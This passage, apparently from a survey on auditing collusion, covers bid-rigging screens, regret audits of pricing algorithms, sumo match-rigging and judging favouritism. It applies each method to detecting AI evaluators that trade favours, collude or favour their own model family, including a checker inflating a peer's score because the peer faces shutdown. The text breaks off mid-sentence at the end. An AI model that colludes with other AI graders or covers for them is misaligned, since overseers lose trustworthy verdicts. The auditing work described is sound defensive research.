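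Suppose four cartel members bid 100, 105, 106 and 107. The coefficient of variation is 3.0%, and the gap between the two lowest bids is five times the standard deviation of the losing bids, a sign of an isolated winner. If an honest outsider then bids 92, the coefficient of variation doubles to 6.1%. A screen that flags auctions below a fixed cut-off, for example 5%, would flag the first auction and miss the second, although the cartel behaved identically in both.

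Wallimann, Imhof and Huber deal with this in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* by calculating the screens for every group of three or four bids. In the example, one group of four contains only the cartel members, and its coefficient of variation is still 3.0%. They then give the average, median, lowest and highest values to a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They train it on Swiss tenders that investigators have already classified as collusive or competitive.

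They compared this with two earlier methods. One applies fixed cut-offs to two screens, and the other uses machine learning on screens calculated from all the bids together. The real tenders below come from cartels in See-Gaster and Graubünden and include outsiders' bids. The simulated ones are tenders from the Ticino cartel with competitive bids added.

| Method | Correct, simulated outsiders | Correct, real outsiders |
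|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-offs | about 50% with three outsiders | about 50% |
| Machine learning, all bids together | 72–84% | 61–77% |
| Machine learning, groups of bids | 77–86% | 67–84% |

The fixed cut-offs caught only 8% to 14% of the real collusive tenders that included outside bidders. Yet the same method led the Swiss authority to open its See-Gaster case. It could help identify a suspicious region even though it was poor at classifying individual tenders.

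In the simulation, adding more outsiders didn't reduce the new method's accuracy, but in the real data, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points as the proportion of competitive bids rose. Wallimann and colleagues suggest that real cartel members sometimes bid more competitively when they face outsiders, which the simulation didn't allow for.

Even without outsiders, machine learning classified only 81% to 83% of tenders correctly. If 2% of tenders are rigged and a classifier is right 82% of the time for both honest and rigged tenders, only about one in twelve of the tenders it flags would be rigged. An authority would do better to look for firms or regions with many flagged tenders.

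A classifier can also fail in a new market, because Swiss road builders may leave different bidding patterns from Japanese bridge builders. The training data also includes only cartels that got caught. When the CMA fined ten British demolition and asbestos-removal firms £60 million in 2023, its evidence included emails, text messages and a notebook recording what firms owed one another for rigged bids. Cartels that are more careful about leaving such records may never appear in the training data.

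*Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) focuses on transferring models between markets. It represents the data as a network and trains a model to classify each point using information from connected points. The model learns how much weight to give each connected point. It can therefore use relationships that a list of separate tenders leaves out, but training it still requires examples of known collusion.

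In January 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was piloting an AI tool to screen public procurement for bid rigging, according to *CMA unveils AI-powered tool to combat bid rigging in public procurement* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). In 2026, the CMA reported that screening pilots with government departments had begun to produce live enforcement leads. It calls its in-house system the Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool.

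A classifier can detect collusion between AI evaluators even if they have no stake in their verdicts, but the auditor needs examples of proven collusion to train it. Laboratory experiments can supply some, though a classifier trained on staged collusion may not recognise real collusion. Low variance in scores is also a poor warning sign, because honest evaluators that share a model or a blind spot will often give similar scores.

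### Measuring a pricing algorithm's regret

Online sellers increasingly let software set their prices. An auditor can measure the software's regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by charging a different price. If two sellers' algorithms keep prices high together, each seller could usually earn more in the short run by undercutting the other, so both algorithms have high regret.

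Hartline and colleagues built an audit on this idea in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops it further. They use calibrated regret, which finds the best replacement for each price the algorithm charged:

regret = Σₚ maxₚ′ [profit if p′ had replaced p − actual profit at p].

The sum runs over the prices the algorithm used. The algorithm passes only if its average regret approaches zero over time. A weaker test would compare the algorithm only with the best single price, but the 2025 paper shows with an example that this would let through more algorithms that promote collusion.

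Calculating regret requires some knowledge of the seller's costs. Suppose an algorithm charges £20 and sells to 30% of visitors, when it would have sold to 60% at £16.

| Cost per sale | Profit per visitor at £20 | Profit per visitor at £16 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £3.00 | £3.60 | £0.60 |
| £13 | £2.10 | £1.80 | none |

The two prices are equally profitable if the cost is £12. An auditor who knows only that the cost is between £8 and £14 can't tell whether £20 is too high. In the 2025 paper's experiments, a regulator that knew very little about a seller's cost could miss prices above the competitive level.

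The auditor also needs to know what would have happened at other prices. The original audit required the algorithm to give every possible price some chance of being used, which forces sellers to try prices they expect to be bad. The 2025 version drops this requirement, but a log of final prices is still not enough, because the auditor needs a record of how likely the algorithm was to choose each price.

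Many AI evaluators could provide the equivalent record, because a language model calculates probabilities for "pass" and "fail" before it answers, and its operator may be able to save them. Deciding what each verdict is worth is harder. Wrongly passing dangerous code and wrongly failing a spelling correction shouldn't count the same, and an auditor who is unsure of these values will have the same trouble as one who is unsure of a seller's costs.

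### Prices that rise as more firms adopt the same software

Competing firms sometimes buy their pricing software from the same company. In the United States, plaintiffs have accused landlords using RealPage and Yardi software, and hotels using Rainmaker software, of adopting it under an illegal agreement. Shared software can make prices similar even without an agreement, so similar prices are weak evidence of one. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, proposes a way to tell whether the firms decided together to adopt the software.

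In his model, the software helps a firm by raising prices when demand is strong and lowering them when demand is weak. A firm will pay the developer up to the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it. If firms decide separately whether to buy, the developer has no reason to push up the average price. Higher prices would help the firms that use the software, but they would help a firm without it even more, because it could undercut the others. Firms would therefore pay less for the software.

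If the firms agree to adopt together, no member can count on staying out while the others raise their prices. The developer can then maximise the firms' joint profit, as a cartel manager would. As more firms join, fewer are left to undercut them, so the average price rises. The table applies Harrington's formulas to the numbers in his examples.

| Share of firms using the software | Users' average price, separate decisions | Users' average price, joint decision | Other firms' price, joint decision |
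|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88 | 97 | 89 |
| 50% | 88 | 113 | 94 |
| 75% | 88 | 142 | 105 |

The auditor needs to know which firms use the software and what they charge, and the share of firms using it has to vary across markets or over time. The auditor can then use a regression to test whether users' average price rises with that share. Harrington considers this more reliable than comparing users' prices with non-users' prices, because the two groups may have different costs.

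Costs and demand can still mislead the auditor. If high-cost firms adopt the software first, users' average price may fall as lower-cost firms join, which could hide an agreement. Unusual demand can cause a false alarm, because the software reacts more strongly to demand when more firms use it. In a sample taken only from boom months, users' average price would rise with adoption even if every firm had decided independently.

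Harrington demonstrates the test with a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2023). In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing software. This matches his prediction for a joint decision to adopt, but the stations could also have adopted separately and their algorithms then learned to avoid price wars. The test also can't identify which adopters were part of an agreement. Harrington presents it as one piece of evidence to use with others. He discloses that a defendant in litigation over hotels' use of a data analytics company retained him after he began his own study.

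A similar situation could arise if competing suppliers of AI agents all bought the same grading model to certify their agents' work. An auditor could check whether the grader's pass rate rises as more suppliers adopt it, without any change in the quality of the work. But Harrington's test works because a developer gains from higher average prices only when firms adopt together. A supplier might pay extra for a lenient grader even when acting alone, so a high pass rate would not show that the suppliers had agreed.

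## Coordination that leaves competitive-looking data

In the Swiss canton of Ticino, 17 road-building firms rigged almost every contract from January 1999 to March 2005. In *Swimming in Dark Water*, Imhof, Madies and Huber use the cartel's written rules to reconstruct how it worked. They also run Bajari and Ye's tests on the cartel's bids, and most pairs of firms pass as competitors.

### The rules of the Ticino cartel

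The firms adopted a three-page agreement in December 1998. Every week, an owner or senior manager from each firm had to attend a meeting and announce all public tenders and any private job worth more than 20,000 francs. The group then decided who would get each one, based mainly on how much work a firm already had and how close it was to the site. If the firms disagreed, they held a secret ballot in which those with an interest in the contract abstained.

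Each firm had to calculate a full bid. The group then agreed on the lowest bid, and any other firm with a lower price had to raise it. A firm had to be able to justify every item in a cover bid from its costs, and no two cover bids could be for the same amount. Under the agreement, some losing bids were even supposed to be good enough for the buyer to consider seriously.

A firm that cheated risked losing its supply of asphalt, and no firm received money for losing a bid. Asphalt cools too much to use after about an hour and a half, so it had to come from nearby. Twelve of the firms jointly controlled 60% to 80% of the local supply, and members had agreed not to sell any to outsiders.

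The contracts mostly went to firms with low costs. Imhof and colleagues trained a model to tell the lowest bid on a contract from the second-lowest. The model was right about 70% of the time when it used distances and workloads, but 55% of the time, little better than chance, when it used how long each firm had waited for a win, how much the firm had already won and how many cover bids it had made. The evidence is stronger for distance than for workload. Among firms bidding alone, workload had no clear effect on who won, although the agreement described it as normally the most important criterion.

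### Why most pairs passed

The study ran both tests on every pair of firms with enough shared contracts.

| Test | Pairs that failed during the cartel | Pairs that failed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of residuals | 17 of 103 (17%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| Exchangeability | 34 of 103 (33%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |

All 103 pairs were colluding, but only 17 failed the correlation test, so it missed 86. In an honest market, about five pairs would fail by chance, and only two of the 17 failures remain significant after the study's correction for multiple testing. Fifty-six pairs passed both tests. The study's summary gives that number as 43, but its pair-by-pair results add up to 56.

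The exchangeability test did worse in one respect, because it flagged a larger share of pairs after the cartel collapsed than before. The later figures come from only 40 tenders, and six of the 14 failures involve the same firm, so they may be poor evidence of how competing firms behave. But they give an auditor no reason to think the test can distinguish the two periods.

The tests missed so much mainly because the rigged bids still followed costs. Suppose three firms would honestly bid 100,000, 105,000 and 112,000 francs, and a cartel raises each bid by 45%, to about 145,000, 152,000 and 162,000. The cheapest firm still wins, and the percentage gaps between the bids stay the same. The study's regression predicts the logarithm of each bid and gives each contract its own constant. That constant absorbs the whole 45%, which leaves the same residuals as honest bidding. The Ticino firms adjusted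 their cover bids individually rather than by a fixed percentage, which may be why some pairs failed the tests.

Testing for exchangeability didn't help much either, because every bidder in the data belonged to the cartel and followed the same rules, so there were no outsiders to compare them with.

Even the 17 failures are hard to interpret. Sixteen of them are negative correlations, and the constant for each contract pushes correlations below zero. With an average of 5.8 bids per tender, two honest firms would have a correlation of about −0.2, and six of the failing pairs are not far from that, between −0.25 and −0.36. But firms 6 and 11 passed with a correlation of 0.12 over 93 shared tenders, which would be clearly significant against a benchmark of −0.2.

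Imhof and colleagues compared the cartel's bids with those of the following year, adjusting for distance, workload and season. Their machine-learning estimates of the overcharge range from 56% to 95%. A simpler regression, which also allows for a price trend, gives 45% for all bids and 56% for the lowest ones.

They conclude that the overcharge was at least 45%. That figure is the lowest of their estimates, but its 95% confidence interval runs from barely above zero to about 110%, so the true overcharge could be well below 45%. The comparison would also exaggerate the overcharge if the firms began a price war when the cartel collapsed.

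The public engineers who estimated the cost of each job didn't notice the cartel. While it operated, bids were close to their estimates or higher, and afterwards the lowest bids fell to about 30% below them. The engineers had probably based their estimates on earlier bids, which the cartel had already inflated. Bajari and Ye's method divides each bid by an estimate of this kind. A company makes the same mistake if it judges a panel of AI evaluators against the panel's own past scores, because if every evaluator has been ten points too generous from the start, the new scores won't look unusual.

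Imhof and colleagues think simple screens based on the spread of the bids would probably have caught the cartel. This is a hindsight judgment, but it is plausible because a cartel can make its bids follow costs and still leave odd gaps between them.

### Auditing one agent at a time

The Ticino firms charged too much, so someone who knew the right price could have caught them. Xu and colleagues study coordination that leaves each agent's own pattern of bids unchanged, so an auditor can't detect it even with a perfect benchmark for each agent.

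Suppose two buyers bid for an item, and the higher bid wins and goes to the seller. Each buyer's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the bids are independent, the chance that both are below x is x², so the higher bid averages

∫₀¹ x × 2x dx = 2/3.

If the bids always move together, they are equal, so the higher one averages only 1/2. The seller loses a quarter of its revenue even though neither buyer bids less on average.

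| How the two bids are related | Each buyer's average bid | Average higher bid |
|---|---|---|
| They move together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| They are independent | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| One is high when the other is low | 1/2 | 3/4 |

In all three cases, an auditor who reads one buyer's record sees bids spread evenly between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues prove that a test on such a record has power equal to its false-positive rate. If it flags 5% of honest buyers, it also flags 5% of coordinating ones, however strongly they coordinate and however long the record is. This is because the data have the same distribution whether or not the buyer is coordinating, so the test must raise an alarm equally often.

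Shah and Peters's theorem also implies that an auditor can't reliably detect coordination, but because the auditor lacks a safe assumption about the circumstances, even with both agents' decisions in hand. Here the auditor loses the evidence by separating the records. In the simulations where a test on pairs always detected strong coordination, a set of six tests on a single bidder flagged perfectly coordinated bidders only 2% of the time, even after 20,000 rounds.

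A test on pairs of bidders can detect weaker correlations when the log is longer. With eight bidders and a correction for testing all 28 pairs, the test has an even chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.10 after 1,000 rounds, or about 0.03 after 10,000. These figures assume that honest pairs are uncorrelated, but Xu and colleagues' own Ethereum data show that this assumption can be very wrong.

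Tests on a single agent work if whatever links the agents persists from one round to the next. In a simulation where it persisted moderately, the correlation between a bidder's consecutive residuals was 0.40. An auditor can look for this correlation, though a run of similar tasks could also cause it.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's subtitle, *Price-Level Audits Are Blind by Construction*, suggests. It covers only agents whose individual bids look exactly as they would under competition. Agents that push prices up would still be visible. The theorem also doesn't cover Chassang and colleagues' tests for missing bids, because those compare each bid with rivals' bids.

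Bidders whose bids move together don't always gain when the seller loses. Suppose two buyers value an item at 1 and a third always bids 0.9. If the first two switch from independent bids to identical ones, their expected profit falls from 0.0093 to 0.0050 because they outbid the third buyer less often. The coordinating group did gain in every simulation where all the bids varied unpredictably. Still, an auditor who finds a dependence between bids that hurts the seller can't assume that someone is profiting from it.

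Measuring each AI evaluator's error rate separately can hide coordination between them. Suppose a company releases code only if two checkers both pass it, and each checker wrongly passes 10% of faulty code. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of faulty code gets through, but if they always make the same mistakes, 10% does. Each checker's own error rate is 10% in both cases, so certifying them separately would miss a tenfold difference in risk. To detect it, the company needs a log that records both checkers' verdicts on each piece of code.

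### Regret audits

An audit of a pricing algorithm's regret also uses one agent's record, but it measures how much more the agent could have earned by choosing differently. In Xu and colleagues' model, the coordinating bidders have regret, but the honest bidders have even more. Higher regret is therefore not a sign of coordination in this model.

Each honest bid contains random noise, and the bidder would earn the most by removing all of it. Noise costs two bidders less when they share it, because a bidder who goes too high faces a rival who has also gone too high. A perfectly coordinated bidder would earn the most by removing only half of its noise.

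In one simulation, items were worth between 0 and 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.10. Honest bidders had an average regret of 0.0084, compared with about 0.0024 for strongly coordinated bidders. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore also pass the coordinated ones.

This finding depends on what causes the unexplained variation in honest bids. If it is noise, as the model assumes, the audit has the problem that Xu and colleagues describe. But if honest bidders are responding sensibly to information the auditor lacks, they may have little regret, and a strict audit could still separate them from colluders. Xu and colleagues found lower regret for the coordinated bidders in every configuration they simulated but haven't proved that this always happens.

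### Whether cartels adapt to screens

The Ticino firms made their cover bids convincing to public buyers. A cartel that knows which statistics an authority uses could try to design its bids to pass a screen as well. Harrington showed in a model that if sudden price changes attract attention, a cartel will raise its price gradually. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of cartels in railway procurement, points out that firms can try to beat screening algorithms, but that the extra effort leaves more evidence for prosecutors.

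A screen might also make collusion easier, because cartel members could use the threat of an investigation to deter one another from breaking their agreement. Cyrenne (1999), in *On antitrust enforcement and the deterrence of collusive behaviour*, and Harrington both raised this concern, using models in which large, rapid price changes can trigger an investigation.

*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that works roughly like this. Two firms with no costs bid repeatedly for contracts worth up to £100. If both bid £100, each earns £50 per contract on average. A firm that undercuts the other earns almost £100 once, and then a price war brings profits to zero. If the firms value profit from each contract at 40% of profit from the one before, colluding forever is worth 50 / (1 − 0.4), or about £83. That is less than a firm earns by undercutting,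 so the cartel can't survive.

Now an authority announces that it will investigate both firms if the winning price suddenly changes. A firm that undercut the other would start a price war and also be investigated. If the expected fine is large enough, neither firm undercuts, and the two firms, which could not have colluded without the screen, can do so until the authority runs its test.

Ortner and colleagues propose using what they call safe tests, which a firm that bids competitively is almost certain to pass once there is enough data, whatever its rivals do and whatever it knows about them. A firm that leaves the cartel and bids competitively can expect to pass, so the remaining members can't use the test to threaten it. Ortner and colleagues prove that safe tests don't create meaningful new opportunities for collusion. Chassang and colleagues make the same point about their own tests,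 which allow for almost any information that bidders might have.

However, any cartel that survives in the model adjusts its bids so that it almost always passes the safe tests. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that firms are competing.

Adjusting bids to pass a test can still cost a cartel money. One safe test checks for too many near-ties. If preparing a bid costs at least 2% of the maximum price, a competitive firm should lose by less than 0.1% of that price in no more than about 5% of auctions, because otherwise it would gain by bidding slightly less. Two colluding firms that both bid the maximum would fail this test. To pass, they have to win some contracts at lower prices, and if they were only just patient enough to collude, the lost profit can end the cartel.

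Ortner and colleagues also assess the older tests:

- Bajari and Ye's correlation test is safe if their assumptions hold, because an honest firm that doesn't communicate with anyone bids independently of everyone else.
- Their exchangeability test isn't necessarily safe. If two cartel members react to distance in opposite ways, a third firm can't match both, so it will fail however it bids.
- A test for sudden price changes isn't safe, because an honest firm's prices may also jump when a cartel around it has a price war.

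An authority can still use an unsafe test if it investigates only firms that fail a safe test as well.

The correlation test is harder to make safe for AI evaluators. Honest evaluators built on the same model may make related errors, which breaks the test's assumption of independence. An honest evaluator can also fail the test if another evaluator sees its verdicts and copies them, because the two will then be correlated. Sealed bids prevent this copying in an honest auction, and a company could do the same by hiding verdicts until all the evaluators have finished.

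Ortner and colleagues offer some evidence that real cartels adapt. Authorities often look for bids that are unusually close together. A cartel trying to avoid this screen might well leave the gap that Chassang and colleagues' test detects. About 400 auctions in Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009 had that gap, and winning bids near the maximum price were rare there too.

They call this evidence "suggestive", and there is another explanation. *Complementary Bidding and the Collusive Arrangement* (2025) studied a procurement cartel and found clusters of bids and a gap around the winning bid. The cartel's members testified that both patterns arose naturally from their system of cover bids. The gap in Tsuchiura could therefore have appeared even if no firm there was trying to avoid a screen. Kawai and Nakabayashi's experiment with firms that knew about their test is more direct evidence of adaptation.

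## Finding exchanged favours in results and scores

A cartel can adjust its bids to pass a test on each auction. Agents who exchange favours over time leave a different kind of evidence, because they have to repay each other. An auditor can look for odd results where a favour would be worth most, then check what happens when the same two agents meet again. *Forensic Economics* (Zitzewitz, 2012) places such tests within the wider search for evidence of hidden behaviour, such as teachers cheating on exams or road builders skimping on materials.

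### The eighth win

The best-known example comes from sumo wrestling. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) studied more than 32,000 bouts, almost every official one in the top ranks of Japanese sumo between January 1989 and January 2000. Each wrestler fights once a day in a 15-day tournament. Wrestlers who win at least eight bouts rise in the rankings, and the rest fall.

An ordinary win in a sumo tournament moves a wrestler up about three places in the rankings, but the eighth win moves him up about 11. Duggan and Levitt roughly estimate that each place is worth $3,000 a year. A wrestler who starts the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore has far more to gain than an opponent with eight wins has to lose, so both could profit from a deal.

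Among the wrestlers, 12.2% finished with seven wins and 26.0% with eight. If all wrestlers were equally good and every bout was honest, both figures would be 19.6%. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win beat opponents who didn't about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12, and was not significant on day 11.

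If the wrestler in need wins half of honest bouts and all rigged ones, a 25-point excess means that half of these last-day bouts were rigged (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%).

### What happens when they meet again

A wrestler with more to gain might simply try harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked at later bouts between the same two wrestlers. About three-quarters of the wrestlers who met when one needed the win met again within a year. The table follows the wrestler who needed the win in the last three days of a tournament and shows how far his win rate was above or below normal, in percentage points.

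| Bout against the same opponent | If he won when he needed to | If he lost |
|---|---|---|
| One or two bouts earlier | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| Next bout | −8.2 | −5.6 |
| The bout after that | +3.1 | −6.1 |

Wrestlers who won when they needed to had a win rate about 10 percentage points lower in their next bout against the same opponent than in the ones just before, then recovered. Those who lost when they needed to win were a little below average throughout, with no similar dip. Extra effort doesn't explain this difference. Revenge by the beaten opponent is also an unlikely explanation, because it should make rematches after ordinary bouts tend to reverse the result too, and Duggan and Levitt found no such tendency.

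The 10-point dip is about two-thirds of the average excess over the last three days. Duggan and Levitt think a dip of this size is too little in return for throwing a bout, so they suspect that wrestlers also paid each other in cash, though they have no data on payments.

Several other checks point to rigging:

- The excess disappeared in three tournaments held when the media were reporting on match-rigging.
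- Wrestlers live and train in groups called stables, and some pairs of stables seem to have had an arrangement. If wrestlers in need did 10 points better in other bouts between two stables, a wrestler in need was 3 points more likely to win this one.
- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one in need won 26 points more often than usual. Bouts involving a supposedly honest wrestler showed no significant excess.

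Other results were weaker evidence of rigging. In theory, deals should be easier between wrestlers who meet often and harder for a wrestler about to retire, who can't promise to return a favour. But the number of recent meetings made no clear difference, and the effect of being in the last year of a career was not statistically significant. The excess wins also disappeared when the opponent was competing for a tournament prize. That fits the rigging theory, but such an opponent would also try harder in an honest bout.

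### What the text messages confirmed

Until February 2011, Japan's sumo association denied that wrestlers rigged bouts. Then text messages that police had seized in a gambling investigation proved that some did, and the association sanctioned 23 people. *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo* (Hori and Iwamoto, 2013) later repeated the analysis with data up to July 2012. The figures below, again in percentage points, are for the top two divisions without their highest-ranked stars.

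| Period | Excess wins on the last day | Change in the next tournament after winning when in need | Same change after losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1989 to January 2000 | 27.2 | −14.5 | −1.0 |
| March 2000 to January 2011 | 10.9 | −3.0 | −3.2 |
| May 2011 to July 2012 | 6.8 | −3.1 | +0.1 |

In the first period, both halves of the test gave clear results. In the second, wrestlers in need still won too often, but those who won did no worse in the rematch than those who lost. The text messages show that some wrestlers were rigging bouts by the end of that period, so the lack of a repayment pattern doesn't rule out rigging. Wrestlers may have been paying for wins in cash instead of losing the rematch in return.

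The sanctions also match the results quite well. In the last three days of competition in the second period, wrestlers in need had an excess of 20.5 points when the association later sanctioned both wrestlers, 12.2 points when it sanctioned one, and 4.5 points when it sanctioned neither. Even the 4.5-point excess is significantly above zero, so the investigation may have missed some people.

Hori and Iwamoto conclude that statistically detectable rigging nearly disappeared after the scandal. But they had data from only eight tournaments, and their estimate for the last three days has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.5 to 9.9 points. This rules out the 18-point excess of the 1990s but not the 8-point excess of the following decade.

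It is also unclear why rigging declined after 2000. *Corruption in Professional Sumo* (Dietl, Lang and Werner, 2008) found that rigging fell after January 2000 and returned between 2003 and 2006, and that the special reward for the eighth win disappeared and returned at about the same time. If so, this is good evidence that the reward drives the rigging, but Hori and Iwamoto doubt that the eighth win's importance to wrestlers changed that much.

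### Judges who trade votes

Winter sports judges resemble AI evaluators more than wrestlers do, because they score other people's work. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), Zitzewitz found that judges give higher scores to athletes from their own country than other judges do. In figure skating, the difference was 0.45 times the usual standard deviation of judges' scores for a single performance. An auditor could detect a bias that large in 20 to 25 performances.

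This comparison treats the other judges as neutral. If they have traded votes with the judge from the skater's country, their scores are too high as well. Zitzewitz therefore also compared the scores these judges gave the same skaters with and without a compatriot on the panel, and found that the scores were higher with one.

Suppose a compatriot on a panel of nine adds 3 units to a skater's score, and each of the other eight judges adds 1. These proportions are close to what Zitzewitz found. The panel adds 11 units, 8 of them (73%) from the other judges. An auditor who compares the compatriot only with the rest of the panel sees a gap of 2 units and would infer that favouritism raised the average score by 2/9, or 0.22. The true increase is 11/9, or 1.22. Anyone who measures an AI judge's favouritism by comparing it with other judges on the same answer can underestimate it in the same way.

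A French judge may favour French skaters because of national taste, but that wouldn't explain why an Italian judge favours them more when a French judge is on the panel. The Italian judge might be conforming, expecting a high French score and not wanting to stand out. But skaters also scored slightly higher when a compatriot was judging a different discipline at the same event and so wasn't scoring them. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) estimated this benefit at 0.09 points in data from 2003 to 2009, compared with 0.39 points for a compatriot on the skater's own panel.

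A scandal at the 2002 Olympics centred on an alleged trade of this kind. A French judge said her federation had pressed her to back a Russian pair in return for Russian support for French ice dancers, but she later withdrew the statement. Zitzewitz excluded that pairs competition from his data but still found an eastern bloc that included France and Russia and a western one that included Canada and the United States.

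The skating evidence is less direct than the sumo evidence because it doesn't link a particular favour to its repayment. It also can't show which scores were right. As Zitzewitz acknowledges, a judge from the skater's own country could be correcting an unfair bias against the skater.

### Ski jumping, and hiding the judges' names

Ski jumping judges also favour their compatriots, but the other judges on the panel don't favour those jumpers too. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014), Zitzewitz reports that the other four judges lower their scores very slightly when a jumper has a compatriot on the panel, which cancels the advantage. In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski studied competitions from 2010 to 2017 and also found that judges favoured compatriots, but saw no significant change in the other judges' scores.

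Zitzewitz attributes this to how the sports chose their judges. Ski jumping's international federation picked the least biased judges for events like the Olympics, while skating's national federations picked the most biased. The voting rules may also have mattered. Until 2002, a skater's place depended on the median of the judges' rankings, so one biased judge could do little alone, but a majority voting together could decide the result.

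After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union stopped publishing which judge gave which score. It argued that judges could then break a deal without their partners finding out. But outsiders could no longer check individual judges or separate favouritism from vote trading. Zitzewitz could still measure the combined effect of the two by comparing a skater's scores with and without a compatriot on the panel.

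The combined effect rose by about 20% after judging became anonymous. The increase was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that anonymity made judging worse. But panels had also grown from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted any one judge's influence, and there was no sign of the improvement the union wanted. The union ended anonymous judging before the 2016–17 season, according to *home country preference analysis* (2018).

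Dropping the highest and lowest scores may work better against a judge who acts alone than against a group. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores in freeski halfpipe, which adopted this rule in the 2018/19 season. Before the change, judges scored compatriots higher than the other judges did, by 0.43 points out of 100 for men and 0.58 for women. Afterwards, the gaps were −0.10 for men and 0.21 for women. The sport also introduced an automatic alert for unusual scores a season or so later, which may have contributed. Neither measure would necessarily stop a group of judges who raise their scores together.

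### Two evaluators near a pass mark

To apply the sumo test to AI evaluators, an auditor needs the value of a favour to change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. In sumo, a wrestler's earlier results determine how much the next win is worth. A pass mark can similarly affect how much a higher score is worth to an AI agent.

Suppose two suppliers each run an agent and an evaluator, and each evaluator grades the other supplier's agent. In every round, each agent does ten randomly chosen tasks and needs seven passes to stay in use. If it has six passes after nine tasks, the tenth verdict decides whether it stays. With a normal pass rate of 60%, this happens about a quarter of the time, so 800 rounds give about 400 deciding verdicts across the two agents.

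The auditor also looks at how each favour might be returned. After evaluator A gives a deciding verdict, the auditor checks the first verdict that evaluator B gives the agent from A's supplier in the next round.

| Verdict | Cases | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth task, when it decides nothing | 1,200 | 720 (60%) |
| Tenth task, when it decides the result | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Return verdict after a deciding pass | 320 | 240 (75%) |
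| Return verdict after a deciding fail | 80 | 48 (60%) |

A shared taste for one style of work would raise the pass rate on every task, so it doesn't explain a jump from 60% to 80% on only the deciding ones. But the jump could still have an innocent cause. An agent that knows its total may work harder on the last task, or an evaluator may be reluctant to fail an agent by a single point.

Neither of these explains the last two rows. One agent's extra effort gives the other evaluator no reason to be generous to a different agent in the next round. The difference between 75% and 60% has a p-value of about 0.008, but the same percentages from a quarter as much data would give about 0.18. If favours explain the whole pattern, the evaluators gave about 200 of them and repaid about 120.

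A temporary change that made both evaluators more lenient could look like repayment. The auditor can check whether they also became more lenient towards other suppliers' agents, and whether the leniency continued after the next round.

No published study appears to have tried this test on AI agents that grade one another, but some recent work comes close. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 AI agents graded each other, and showing the agents' identities affected the scores. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models academic reviewers who trade favourable reviews. It argues that the hard part is writing a favourable review that other reviewers will believe, and that language models make this easy. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) included language models in a simulated peer-review game and reports "in-group sabotage" that its model of payoffs does not predict. An auditor who looks only for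 profitable favours could miss such sabotage.

### When the test is silent

Sumo's lower divisions also have a threshold, because trainees fight seven bouts per tournament and the fourth win is especially valuable. Hori and Iwamoto found no excess wins among trainees who needed it, probably because there was little match-fixing to detect. Most trainees face an opponent with the same record, so both need the win. They also have little money to pay for one and rarely meet the same opponent in the next tournament.

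In other cases, the test can miss real favours. If two evaluators meet only once, the auditor can still look for excess passes near the threshold but can't use repayment to separate favours from effort. If there is no threshold and every pass is worth the same, the auditor doesn't know where to look for the excess.

Two evaluators could also always save each other's agents. Their choices wouldn't depend on the previous round, so the last two rows of the table would look the same. With many pairs of evaluators, the auditor could instead use Duggan and Levitt's test for stables, and check whether the evaluators that save a partner's agents unusually often also have their own saved by that partner.

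Some favours need no return. A checker can prefer work from its own model family, or inflate a peer's score because the peer faces shutdown, without making a deal with anyone. Two agents with the same owner also have no need to return each other's favours. These may be the most likely kinds of favouritism among related agents, and an auditor has to look for them in the verdicts themselves.

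## Measuring whether AI judges favour models from their own family

Suppose again that a company's checker passes 70% of the tasks done by agents built on its own model and 55% of the rest. This gap doesn't prove favouritism, because the agents built on its own model may do better work. Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other models can also hide favouritism, since a judge from a weak family can inflate that family's scores and still place it last.

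The auditor can learn more by having other judges grade the same work. If an unrelated checker passes 68% of the first group and 55% of the second, then 13 points of the related checker's 15-point gap reflect a difference in the work that both checkers detect, and only 2 are specific to the related checker. This comparison requires a crossed design, in which every judge scores every candidate's output. Ordinary logs rarely have one, because a task often gets only one verdict, but a company that has kept its agents' output can run more judges on it later.

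### Comparing judges instead of candidates

Awuni and colleagues worked out what goes wrong for judges that pick the better of two answers. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The average support that judge family j gives to candidate family c is

P(j, c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + γ(j, c).

Here μ is the overall average, a(j) is how generous judge j is to all candidates, and b(c) is how strong candidate c looks to the judges as a group. The interaction γ(j, c) is the extra support judge j gives candidate c, so favouritism by family f is γ(f, f). The effects are deviations from an average, so the b's sum to zero across candidates, and the γ's sum to zero across the judges of any one candidate and across the candidates of any one judge.

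Each comparison awards exactly one point in total, so no judge can give every model a high score. Therefore μ is 0.5 and a(j) is zero.

With four families, comparing candidates within one judge gives

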